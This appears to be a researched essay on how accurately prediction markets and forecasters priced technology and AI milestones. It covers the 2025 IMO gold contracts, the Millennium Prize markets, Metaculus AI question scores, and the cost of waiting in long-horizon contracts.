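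*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), the main study of how well such markets work, examined trading at Google, Ford and an unnamed producer of basic materials called Firm X. At all three companies, market prices were more accurate than the forecasts of in-house experts, with mean squared error up to 25% lower. The clearest bias was optimism at Google, where traders overpriced outcomes that would be good for the company. Pricing errors generally shrank over time, and experienced and successful traders tended to bet against them.

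The comparison with experts is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate launch dates. At Ford, for example, the forecasts were of car sales, where experts and markets can both learn from last week's figures, while a launch happens only once. The optimism at Google may be more relevant. A launch on schedule is good news for a company, so traders who overprice good news will expect products too early.

Schwarz created a new internal prediction market at Google in 2020. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) cites over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees. That is more predictions than SciCast collected, but few may have been about products. Schwarz writes in Asterisk that Google's first market, from 2005, had many entertaining questions to attract employees, and that he did the same with his.

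Company markets are also hard to score because managers can act on the price. If a contract on a March launch falls to 20 cents, a manager may move ten engineers to the project and launch in March after all. The traders would then get a poor Brier score even though their forecast helped the company launch on time.

### Polymarket, Kalshi and Hypermind

Technology is a small part of the public exchanges' business. Servan-Schreiber's July 2026 report, which Hypermind published about its own markets, also compares Polymarket and Kalshi by subject. The data come from Brier.fyi, an independent project that selected markets with close counterparts on other platforms and scored each at the midpoint of its life. The market counts below are approximate because the report gives them as percentages.

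| Subject | Polymarket: Brier score (markets) | Kalshi: Brier score (markets) |
|---|---|---|
| Elections and geopolitics | 0.163 (158) | 0.161 (90) |
| Economy | 0.125 (18) | 0.073 (13) |
| Science, technology and health | 0.103 (28) | 0.192 (37) |
| Sports | 0.252 (28) | 0.336 (22) |
| Other | 0.173 (26) | 0.300 (22) |
| All | 0.165 (259) | 0.199 (183) |

Polymarket is most accurate on science, technology and health, while Kalshi is less accurate on that category than on politics. This doesn't show that Polymarket's traders know more about technology, because the two exchanges listed different questions and the samples are tiny. If three of Polymarket's 28 contracts had gone from almost perfectly right to almost perfectly wrong, the gap between the exchanges would have disappeared. The category also combines vaccines with rockets and AI, and many of its questions may not be about dates.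 About 46 of Hypermind's own markets fall into it, but Servan-Schreiber had no score by subject for them.

The same report's calibration figures cover far more markets. The average gap between the price and how often the event happened was 2.0 percentage points across 9,222 Polymarket markets and 1.6 across 347,373 on Kalshi. But 88% of those Kalshi markets were priced between 45 and 50 cents at their midpoint, mostly because Kalshi lists huge numbers of short, repeated contracts that are close to coin flips. Good calibration on those contracts is very weak evidence that the price of a contract on fusion power is accurate.

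For an article in Asterisk, Schwarz collected about 194,000 markets: every market on Polymarket and Kalshi from January 2024 to early March 2026, plus some older ones from Kalshi. He discarded sports, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and other categories that he considered useless, which left 13,500. AI tools from his company then helped him pick out 6,797 that could inform somebody's decision, of which 5,703 had settled. He compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes.

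Schwarz found that markets with more trading were more accurate among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. He found no statistically significant relationship among shorter markets. He suggests that the busiest short markets may attract poorly informed traders to entertaining subjects, or that a few people may account for most of the money. Technology dates tend to be months or years away, so the result for longer markets is the relevant one. It supports the usual assumption that a price backed by little trading deserves less trust, but the correlation may arise because traders prefer questions on which good information is already available.

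Trading in these useful markets has also stopped growing, despite the boom in sports betting. Their accuracy improved until early 2025 but not since. Schwarz illustrates what can go wrong in a thin market with Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets in 2021, which averaged only $8,000 in trading. A contract on German cases passing 35,000 stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, and it settled as Yes. One miss of that size among Kalshi's 37 science, technology and health markets would add 0.025 to the average score.

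Schwarz found dozens of markets, with $25 million in trading, on which company would have the top AI model on a given date. He considers them "too low-quality to be useful to anyone making a decision" because the questions cover periods too short to plan around and rely on a leaderboard he distrusts. These are objections to the questions, so the prices could still be accurate.

### Metaculus, where nobody trades

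Metaculus gives a more detailed record on AI than any of these markets. In 2023 it published an analysis of its settled AI questions by three of its staff, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred. They were responding to a critic who had called the platform's AI forecasts "near chance".

The analysis covers 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions whose answer was a number or a date. It scores the community's median forecast, which gives more weight to recent predictions, and a second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the result away from 50% to correct for the caution of crowds.

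| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Number and date questions (ranked probability score) |
|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted forecast | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed guess | 0.25 | 0.172 |

On yes-or-no questions, the community's skill score is 17% and the weighted forecast's is 27%, well below the roughly 50% for SciCast and Hypermind. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most. It also notes that luck matters a lot with only 64 questions. In a simulation where the community's probabilities were exactly right, it still scored worse than its actual Brier score of 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. This is a fair defence of the community's calibration but a weaker one of its usefulness, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who never went below 29% or above 71% would score about the same.

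The community did better on numbers and dates, with a skill score of 44%. These scores treat the whole range that users could choose from as 1. On a question with an evenly spaced range of ten years, someone who named a single date with certainty and missed by about a year would score 0.096. However, only a few of the 88 questions may have been about dates. Others asked about topics like research funding and the number of papers in a field.

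Users were also too sure of their ranges. In an earlier set of 16 numerical AI questions, only two answers fell within the middle half of the crowd's distribution, when about eight should have. Both were for questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic, which forecasters can estimate by extending a trend.

The same earlier set included 41 questions on whether some development in AI would occur by a stated date, which makes them close to deadline contracts. All the questions ran for less than a year, and half ran for 77 days or less. A quarter of the way through each question's run, the typical forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen in time, but only 11 did. If the forecasts had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been 2.5%. The questions were not independent, because a slow year for AI delays many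 projects at once, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

Another group of questions asked users when an AI milestone would arrive. A question of this type settles only when the milestone arrives, so the late ones were still open and unscored. Seven had settled, six of them earlier than the crowd expected, but with the late ones missing, this doesn't show that the crowd underestimated AI. A fairer check is to take the milestones that the crowd thought more likely than not to have happened by then. There were also seven of these, and only three had happened.

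The platform's scores by horizon, which cover at most 46 AI questions, show a split between the two kinds of forecast.

| Time before settlement | AI questions | Community median | Weighted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| At settlement | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |

A year ahead, the community's median forecast on AI questions was no more accurate than always answering 50%. Across all subjects, the community scored 0.145 at the same horizon, on 334 questions. The weighted forecast for AI showed no such decline in accuracy. With only 13 AI questions, either result could be luck. The rows also contain different questions, because the one-year row includes only questions that stayed open for at least a year. Still, the gap between the median and weighted forecasts suggests that some users knew a good deal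 about AI a year ahead and that the median did not reflect their knowledge.

A market also weights its forecasters, because traders who have been right have more to bet with. Its price may therefore resemble the weighted forecast more than the median. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that selecting the best forecasters improved accuracy much more than choosing between a market and a poll, even though the weaker crowds were three times as large.

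Trading seems to improve accuracy slightly over averaging opinions. *Predicting replicability* (2021) compared markets with surveys on whether 103 published scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Counting any price of at least 50% as a Yes, the markets were right for about 73% of the findings and the surveys for about 66%. The markets were most reliable when prices pointed to failure, and 28 of those 31 findings did fail. These questions were about science and had no date to forecast, but SciCast also showed a modest gain from trading.

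All of the Metaculus figures come from questions that resolved by 2023. Forecasters expected AI milestones too early on those questions, but they may have expected later ones too late.

### Which view the record favours

Human markets have been more accurate than guesswork on well-defined technology questions that settle within a year or two, and slightly more accurate than a simple average of opinions. A company that wants to know whether a component will ship next spring has good reason to check the market price, especially if the market is heavily traded.

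These scores somewhat weaken the sceptics' case, since traders did not find technology hopelessly unpredictable. But none of the scores tests the sceptics' main argument, which is about dates a decade or more away. SciCast lasted 18 months, and most of the settled contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi are short-term.

SciCast also illustrates the shortage of attention that Buterin wants AI traders to relieve. Its questions went days without a forecast, and paying people to look at them brought in far more information. SciCast relieved the shortage with human traders, though, and had to offer them gift cards worth up to $2,250.

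## AI milestones: what markets expected and what happened

Average scores don't show how a price changes over the life of a contract. Traders bet on two AI milestones in mathematics for long enough to show these changes: a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. AI reached both earlier than most forecasters expected, but the achievement might not count under the wording of several contracts.

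### Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to write full proofs for three problems. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points, equivalent to five perfect solutions out of six.

The main market grew out of a disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Math Olympiad (IMO) in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. A reader turned the disagreement into a play-money market on Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

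One early trader reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%, and complained that the bet would lock up the stake for years. Even 40% was well above Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's 8%. Because an AI did win gold, a forecast of 40% gets a Brier score of 0.36, compared with 0.71 for Yudkowsky's forecast and 0.85 for Christiano's (lower is better). The price was closer to the outcome than the forecasts of the two experts whose argument the market was about, but early trading was erratic and one event is too little to rank forecasters.

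Other forecasters started much further from the actual date. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) quotes median forecasts for an AI gold medal of 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. All three revisions moved the date earlier, and the last forecast was still a year too late. Forecasters who use news well should revise in both directions, so this pattern suggests that they updated too slowly, though three revisions is a small sample.

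In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had scored 28 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a silver-medal result, although they took longer than students are allowed. Manifold's chart marks jumps of 20 and 30 percentage points around the reports of the result. By early 2025 traders were buying at 81% and 82%, and one Manifold user called the jump to 85% "a pretty crazy vibeshift" compared with a year before.

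Then the price fell for months. The decline is clearest in a second market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which required a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems, under the students' time limits, reported by 20 August. The recorded prices can be put in chronological order by the number of people who had traded in the market, because that number can only grow.

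| Traders so far | Price of gold in 2025 |
|---|---|
| 52 | 77% |
| 142 | 69% |
| 206 | 51% |
| 216 | 52% |
| 294 | 44% |
| 318 | 38% |

When the price stood at 52%, traders were already discussing a test from 2 April. The main market was below 50% when Christiano posted his final terms for judging it.

On 19 July, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, exactly enough for gold. Google DeepMind reported the same score two days later. Only Google had officially entered and had the Olympiad certify its result, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). One commenter in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) recalled that the main market stood at about 40% just before the first announcement. Another trader remembered it falling from 50% to about 26% in the final week. The price jumped to 93% on the news,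 and the market resolved Yes once Christiano confirmed the result.

### Why the price fell before the result

Part of the decline was a reasonable response to evidence. In March 2025, the leading language models scored below 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires written proofs. Models had done well on problems that require only a final number, and traders on Manifold realized that this skill might not carry over to proofs. Google's Gemini 2.5 then scored about 25% on the same exam, but some traders distrusted the result because the model was tested two weeks after the problems were published.

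The Olympiad is also held only once a year, so by spring an AI had one chance left. No company had announced that it was preparing an attempt, and some traders thought there was a substantial chance that nobody would try. They sold as the exam passed without news.

But silence was weak evidence of failure. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the result relied on recently developed techniques and surprised many researchers at the company, so there was little to leak in the spring. Companies that cooperated with the Olympiad met its organizers on 16 July and agreed to hold their announcements until 28 July. Suppose traders start at 50% and then hear nothing for a week. If silence is equally likely whether or not a laboratory has succeeded, the price should stay at 50%. A fall to 26% is justified only if silence is nearly three times as likely after failure as after success.

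Traders may also have sold because MathArena, an outside evaluation, tested public models on the 2025 problems and none came close to gold. Neither of the winning models was public, so these results were a poor guide to what the laboratories' unreleased models could do.

Hanson's theory implies that people with inside knowledge should have pushed the price up. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said afterwards that the company had chosen not to announce its result on Friday 18 July, to respect the organizers' request. Some employees therefore probably knew of the success while the market was near its lowest point. Play money gave them little reason to risk their jobs by trading on it. With real-money contracts, the obvious bet could lose even if the trader was right about the mathematics.

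The market price of 40% was lower than one forecast published before the contest. In Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, Greg Burnham gave Google's AlphaProof system a 70% chance of gold. Almost all of that probability came from a scenario in which the exam contained at most one hard problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The exam contained one, and it was the only problem that both laboratories failed to solve. AI systems did win gold, but they were general language models rather than AlphaProof.

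Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and attributed this to luck. Using published difficulty ratings, a commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* estimated that no exam in the previous 20 years had five problems this easy. A price near 50% in April was therefore defensible, since AI might have earned only silver on a harder exam. The price's fall in the final week is harder to defend, because the exam ended on 16 July and anyone could then see that most of its problems were within AI's reach.

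### One exam, several contracts

The main market would resolve Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders disagreed about what this meant. In early 2025, one argued that the market could resolve Yes immediately if a new OpenAI model did well on the 2024 problems, provided it had never seen them. Another thought that only an AI built before an exam could count for that exam, and bet 10,000 mana, Manifold's play currency, on No. Christiano then wrote on the site that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone.

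Much of the confusion came from the original exchange. Yudkowsky had talked about the "technical capability" existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had talked about an AI built before the contest. Under Yudkowsky's looser wording, a lab could try the July problems again in December. Christiano said he would have given that version 10% instead of 8%. Either man's word was enough for a Yes, so a doubtful case was also more likely to end in Yes than if both had to agree.

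Manifold also ran a sweepstakes version of the market, but closed it because its criteria were "not really good enough". The play-money version stayed open because Christiano wrote detailed terms. Under these terms, an AI could write its proofs in English or in a formal computer language, but it would get no partial credit. It could generate many candidate proofs as long as it chose one itself. A company could grade its own work if the result looked defensible, but it could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the best.

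The last of these terms determined when the market could settle. OpenAI had three former Olympiad medallists grade its proofs instead of going through the organizers, so a contract that required official certification would have had to wait for Google's result. After the results came out, the mathematician Terence Tao raised a related problem: a team might get extra time, submit only the best of several attempts, or quietly withdraw if it did badly. Christiano's terms already covered the first two. No rule can make a company announce a failure, so traders usually learn only about successes.

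Polymarket's contract on the same event had a clearer source for settling it, but a worse outcome for anyone who read only its first sentence. Under that sentence alone, the contract would pay if "any AI" won a gold medal at the Olympiad by the end of 2025. But the rules also required the website of either the IMO Grand Challenge or the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad to show that an AI had won its prize. According to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trades, 929 people traded about $1 million on the contract. Two AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July, but in the contract's last trades, Yes cost 0.1 cent and No cost 99.9 cents, so traders were practically certain that it would settle as No.

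The Grand Challenge required the AI to be open source before the first day of the contest, and the other prize was also for open-source work. OpenAI and Google had both used private models, so neither qualified. Yudkowsky had noticed the requirement when he made his forecast, and complained that such a "foolish little real-world obstacle" could stop people from judging a claim true even when the technology existed.

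Some traders understood this before the exam. One Manifold user noted that real-money markets were at 30% when the play-money price was 70%, and another replied that the real-money contracts were probably about open-source AI. If both prices were sound, the chance that a gold medal would also satisfy the stricter contract was $0.30/0.70$, or about 43%. The 30% may have been a sensible price for the contract as written, but it would have badly misled a reader who took it as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability.

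Polymarket repeated the wording in its 2026 contract, which names the same two websites. Struct recorded trades at 70 to 82 cents for Yes, on total trading of only $6,000. Orrery's *The market moved* lists the same contract at 73 cents. Anyone who expected the 2025 outcome to recur could buy No for as little as 18 cents. The buyers of Yes either thought a qualifying open-source winner was likely or had not checked how the previous contract ended, and with 99 traders and so little money at stake, few people had a reason to find out which.

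The outcomes of other contracts depended on small differences in which AI systems qualified. In Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, the creator ruled that no public model had won gold, citing MathArena's results. He promised to refund Yes bettors twice their lost winnings if someone found a prompt that won gold on the 2025 problems and worked about as well in 2026. Traders in Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* argued over an older model that had produced proofs with the help of small hints and added software. One objector, who admitted having money on the outcome, thought the use of software invented after the exam should disqualify the result.

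| Contract | What had to happen | Recorded price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Manifold market | Christiano or Yudkowsky accepts that an AI won gold | about 40% | Yes |
| Second Manifold market | Gold under the students' time limits, reported by 20 August | 38% | Conditions met |
| Manifold, published models | An AI published before the exam reaches gold | 12% | Traders disputed what counted |
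| Polymarket | One of two prize websites shows that an AI has won | 0.1 cent in the last trades | Traders expected No |

Scoring these four forecasts against "AI won gold in 2025" gives two moderate misses and two terrible ones, but the terrible ones look much better when scored against their own rules. Researchers who compare platforms by matching contracts with similar titles can easily score forecasts against the wrong event. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader would be "prevented from fulfilling his duties" might in theory pay out if he got stuck in an elevator and missed a meeting.

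### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems. Six were still open in mid-2025, when the Manifold market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI started about 10,000 agents on the problem on 28 August, using an unreleased model, and that they found the solution within 88 hours.

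The 31% forecast of what AI would do was too low. The solution came more than three years before the deadline, which suggests that the traders expected slower progress, though one outcome does not show that they were careless.

The price may have been low partly because the rules were demanding. The proof had to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or be formally accepted by the Clay Institute, and the AI had to produce the complete argument by itself, with people adding "no new mathematical insights". A trader who thought AI had a 60% chance of solving a problem by 2030, and that the solution had a 50% chance of meeting both conditions, would have valued the contract at 30%. A price of 31% is therefore compatible with a belief that AI would probably solve one.

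The condition about unaided work now matters a great deal. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI is the paper's author, but that the paper describes the work as a collaboration between mathematicians and AI models. The contract's conditions could still be met if the mathematicians only chose the problem and checked the proof, but a strict judge would have to rule that they were not met if the mathematicians suggested a step in the argument. One trader had already asked, under Manifold's *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?*, whether a human solution with significant help from AI would count.

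Formal acceptance is less of an obstacle, because reviewers have until the end of 2029. Traders who disliked that condition could instead trade Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?*, which does not require the Clay Institute's recognition.

A companion Manifold market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, divided the years to 2050 into five periods.

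| Period | Price |
|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 31% |
| 2030–2034 | 33% |
| 2035–2039 | 18% |
| 2040–2044 | 10% |
| 2045–2050 | 9% |

The site summarized these prices as 2 March 2034, which is much closer to the average date than to the median. Placing each period's probability at its midpoint gives an average in March 2034, while the median fell in late 2032. A long tail of late dates makes the average more than a year later than the median, so readers who mistake the headline figure from such a market for a median may think traders were more pessimistic than they were.

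If a judge accepts the Navier–Stokes paper, this forecast has a continuous ranked probability score of about four years. A forecaster certain of autumn 2030 would have received the same score. That is a large error for a forecast made little more than a year before the event, although the traders put nearly a third of the probability in the right period.

The market on the year of a solution resolves as "Not Applicable" if no AI has solved a problem by 2051, so its 31% for 2025–2029 is the chance of a solution in those years given that one comes by 2050. The contract on a solution before 2050 traded at around 70%, which implies an overall chance of $0.31\times0.70$, or about 22%, for a solution before 2030. Unless prices moved a good deal between these records, traders were pricing the same event differently elsewhere, because the direct contract on a solution before 2030 stood at 31%. Only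 53 people had traded in the market on the year, and few of them can have been comparing the two prices.

A market's outcome could also depend on which document fixes the date. The companion market uses the year the paper first appears publicly, even as a preprint. Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, whose title differs only by two capital letters, uses the peer-reviewed paper. The two will probably resolve the same way on Navier–Stokes with five-year periods, but with one-year periods they could easily have paid different people for the same proof.

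### Milestones that did not arrive

Traders were rightly doubtful about some harder versions of these achievements. In Manifold's *Will an AI score 1st place on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?*, they bet on whether an AI would match the best student, and the price fell from 26% to 11%. Three members of the Chinese team had perfect scores, seven points ahead of both AI systems. Only eight people had traded by then, so the low price reflects the good judgment of two or three individuals as much as that of a market.

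Christiano had given an AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the contests. The second forecast held up in 2025, when neither laboratory's AI solved the hardest problem. He had expected gold to be easier because some exams contain several problems that suit machines. His reasoning about the difficulty was good, but his probability for the medal was still too low.

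In January 2025, Hassabis said that Google DeepMind would have a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within a year to a year and a half, and a newspaper article that June described one as "imminent". Traders in Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?* gave the team a 13% chance. The year and a half ran out in July 2026 without a published solution, and OpenAI announced its own in September. Traders had good reason to discount a laboratory's optimism about itself. But someone who concluded from the public statements that AI would soon solve the problem would have been nearly right about the date, and could still have lost money by betting on Google DeepMind.

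Public access to a model can also come later than the capability. In Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), the median forecast from 21 forecasters was December 2025. The Manifold creator who ruled on the question judged that no public model won gold at the summer 2025 exam.

None of these contracts resolved No after traders had confidently predicted Yes. The earlier set of 41 short-term AI questions on Metaculus gives clearer evidence of over-optimism, since forecasters expected about 17 developments and 11 happened.

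### What people forecast without a market

Researchers and forecasters, like markets, underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt asked Wei, then his doctoral student, to predict how AI would score by July 2025 on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. Wei predicted 30% and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Four years later, he announced OpenAI's gold medal, on problems that take the best students about a hundred times as long as those in MATH. Forecasters on Hypermind also made predictions about MATH in 2021. Within a year, scores had risen far faster than they expected, as a trader noted on Manifold when the first results came in.

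By 2025, forecasters had improved at this kind of question. At the start of that year, AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, asked 421 people where various measures would stand by year-end. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the answers, found that the median forecast was close on most benchmarks but far off on financial measures.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
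|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
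| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These respondents were unusually confident about AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet they underestimated progress in cybersecurity by 20 points and revenue by almost half. They overestimated progress in software, where they had the most reason for enthusiasm. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate about the coming year as those who expected them later, so people's long-range views did not help identify the better short-term forecasters.

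The benchmark forecasts were good partly because of timing. Results from OpenAI's o3 model came out around the time the survey opened and raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. People who answered after that had a much smaller remaining increase to predict. Benchmarks also produce new scores every few weeks, which gives forecasters a trend to extend. The Olympiad produces one result a year, and its threshold depends on how hard the problems are and how well the students do.

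The cybersecurity forecasts missed partly because many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, which would invite questions about dangerous capabilities. Traders betting on the Olympiad, by contrast, had taken silence as a sign that nothing had happened. In both cases people had to forecast what a company would disclose as well as what its systems could do, and they got the disclosure wrong.

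The survey's revenue question understated the starting figure. It gave $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI number from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold from the figure given. The same growth from the correct figure would have produced a forecast of nearly $22 billion, so the outdated number explains roughly two fifths of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

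Four more questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median respondent gave 60% to an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three increases happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are too few to prove much. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April, so forecasts on the fourth question, about the power to persuade people, could not be scored even if they were right about the technology.

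## Why distant dates are hard to price, and designs that help

The Olympiad contracts settled within a few years of opening. A bet on fusion power by 2040 takes much longer to pay out, and that delay can keep the price wrong even when every trader knows what it should be.

### What it costs to wait

Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a milestone arrives within four years, and everyone who has studied the question puts the chance at 5%. Government bonds pay 5% a year, and the exchange pays no interest on money tied up in contracts. For simplicity, assume that traders care only about average returns and that the contract settles at the end of the four years, even if the milestone arrives sooner.

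Money in bonds grows by a factor of $1.05^4$, or about 1.216. A Yes contract pays 5 cents on average, and 4.1 cents in bonds would grow to the same amount, so buying Yes is worthwhile only below 4.1 cents. A No contract pays 95 cents on average, which 78.2 cents in bonds would match. No costs a dollar minus the price of Yes, so buying it is worthwhile only when Yes costs more than 21.8 cents. At any price in between, a trader who knows that the chance is 5% earns more on average by buying bonds than by trading to correct the price.

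For a true chance $p$, an interest rate $r$ and $T$ years to wait, this band runs from

$$\frac{p}{(1+r)^T}\quad\text{to}\quad 1-\frac{1-p}{(1+r)^T}.$$

The price range is $1-1/(1+r)^T$ wide, here 17.7 cents. The event's true chance shifts the range without changing its width. A 50% event can trade anywhere from 41 to 59 cents, and a 95% event from 78 to 96. The pricing errors that a long wait allows are therefore mostly prices that are too high for unlikely milestones and too low for near-certain ones.

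The band is narrower when the date is closer or when the exchange pays interest. The rows with interest are based on a constant price and on traders reinvesting the payments at 5%.

| Time left | Interest on positions | Worth buying Yes below | Worth buying No when Yes is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | none | 3.1 cents | 41.7 cents |
| 4 years | none | 4.1 cents | 21.8 cents |
| 1 year | none | 4.8 cents | 9.5 cents |
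| 3 months | none | 4.9 cents | 6.2 cents |
| 4 years | 3.5% | 4.7 cents | 10.8 cents |
| 4 years | 4% | 4.8 cents | 8.9 cents |
| 4 years | 5% | 5 cents | 5 cents |

Real deadline contracts are slightly worse for traders who buy No, because No pays only after the deadline has passed, while Yes pays as soon as the milestone is reached.

The band shows how wrong a price can stay once traders have pushed it there. Pushing up the price of an unlikely event takes little money. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) gives the example of a UFO market priced at 2%, where a buyer of No needs about 50 times as much capital as a buyer of Yes. The buyer of No is also usually a skilled trader with other uses for the money, while the buyer of Yes is usually an enthusiast.

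A 2025 Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year was an almost pure test of this. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* reports that the price settled at about 3% in the first days. A sceptic could have won $13,000 from the believers, but only by locking up more than $1 million until December. Under the formula, an impossible event can trade at up to 3.6 cents when nine months remain and bonds pay 5%. The contract resolved as No, and the headline of Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ’s Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) gives the sceptics' return, which is roughly what bonds would have paid.

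Selling before a contract settles, an option Hanson pointed out, helps traders less than it seems to. If the price is at the top of the band, it falls each year by just enough to give holders of No the bond rate, so selling early earns them nothing extra. They may also have to sell at a bad time. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* suggests that some buyers of Yes were counting on such sales. Just before the 2024 American election, contracts on each party winning the other's safest states rose from about 0.3% to 1.5%, because holders of No wanted cash for other bets.

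The relevant interest rate is therefore whatever a trader could earn on other investments, including other contracts on the same exchange. In June 2024, the market price implied a 6.5% chance that the Democrats would win Kentucky, when the true chance was about 1%. Traders were passing up a fairly safe return of 16% a year from betting against the Democrats in order to keep their cash free. At that rate, the four-year contract in the example could trade anywhere from 3 to 48 cents.

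### A test with simulated traders

Kalshi began paying interest on positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, so by early 2026 no contract had earned interest for more than about a year and a half. Instead of studying these contracts, Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, ran 400 laboratory markets, each with ten traders, all of them AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

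Each agent started with an imaginary $10,000 and instructions to end with as much as possible. Half were told to tolerate high risk and half medium risk. The event was artificial, with a true probability of 5% in half the markets and 95% in the others. No agent knew this probability, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made with it, which are good evidence of its value. The agents traded through an order book for ten rounds and then divided their remaining cash between a safe investment and a risky one.

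Half of the markets settled after four days, too soon for the investments to earn much. The other half settled after two years, during which the safe investment paid 8% and the risky one paid 20% on average. Half of the markets of each length also paid traders the safe rate on the market value of their contracts.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
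| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth held in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Gap between best bid and best offer | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Trading per market | $135,000 | $120,000 | $157,000 |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. Without interest, the agents' own estimates differed from the final price by an average of 2.3 points in the two-year markets and 1.6 in the four-day ones. The agents did not close this gap because their money could earn more elsewhere, as the theory predicts.

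The 83% figure is imprecise, because Maresca's significance test is compatible with interest removing anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1 points. Maresca also repeated the analysis using Polymarket's measure of price, the midpoint between bid and offer, instead of the last trade. Neither the longer wait nor the interest then had a statistically significant effect on the final price. The effect on participation (the share of wealth that agents put into contracts) is far too large to be due to chance. But it was measured only among willing traders, because Maresca dropped cautious agents after they rarely bought contracts in trial runs.

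The pricing error was surprisingly small. Maresca extended a model by the economist Antweiler, which predicts that a 5% event two years away will trade at about 11.5 cents, or 6.5 points too high, because correcting a small error pays better on the cheap side of the market. Someone who buys Yes at 18 cents when it is worth 20 gains 11.1%, while someone who buys No at 80 cents when it is worth 82 gains 2.5%. Human markets have shown errors of about the predicted size. Page and Clemen's 2013 study of 1,787 markets on all kinds of subjects found that prices on Intrade, a now-defunct exchange, were off by 4.7 to 10.9 points more than 100 days before settlement.

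Maresca suggests that the older estimates exaggerate the problem because distant events are also harder to know about. But limited knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because traders who know little can still be well calibrated. Events priced at 20 cents should happen a fifth of the time, however far off they are.

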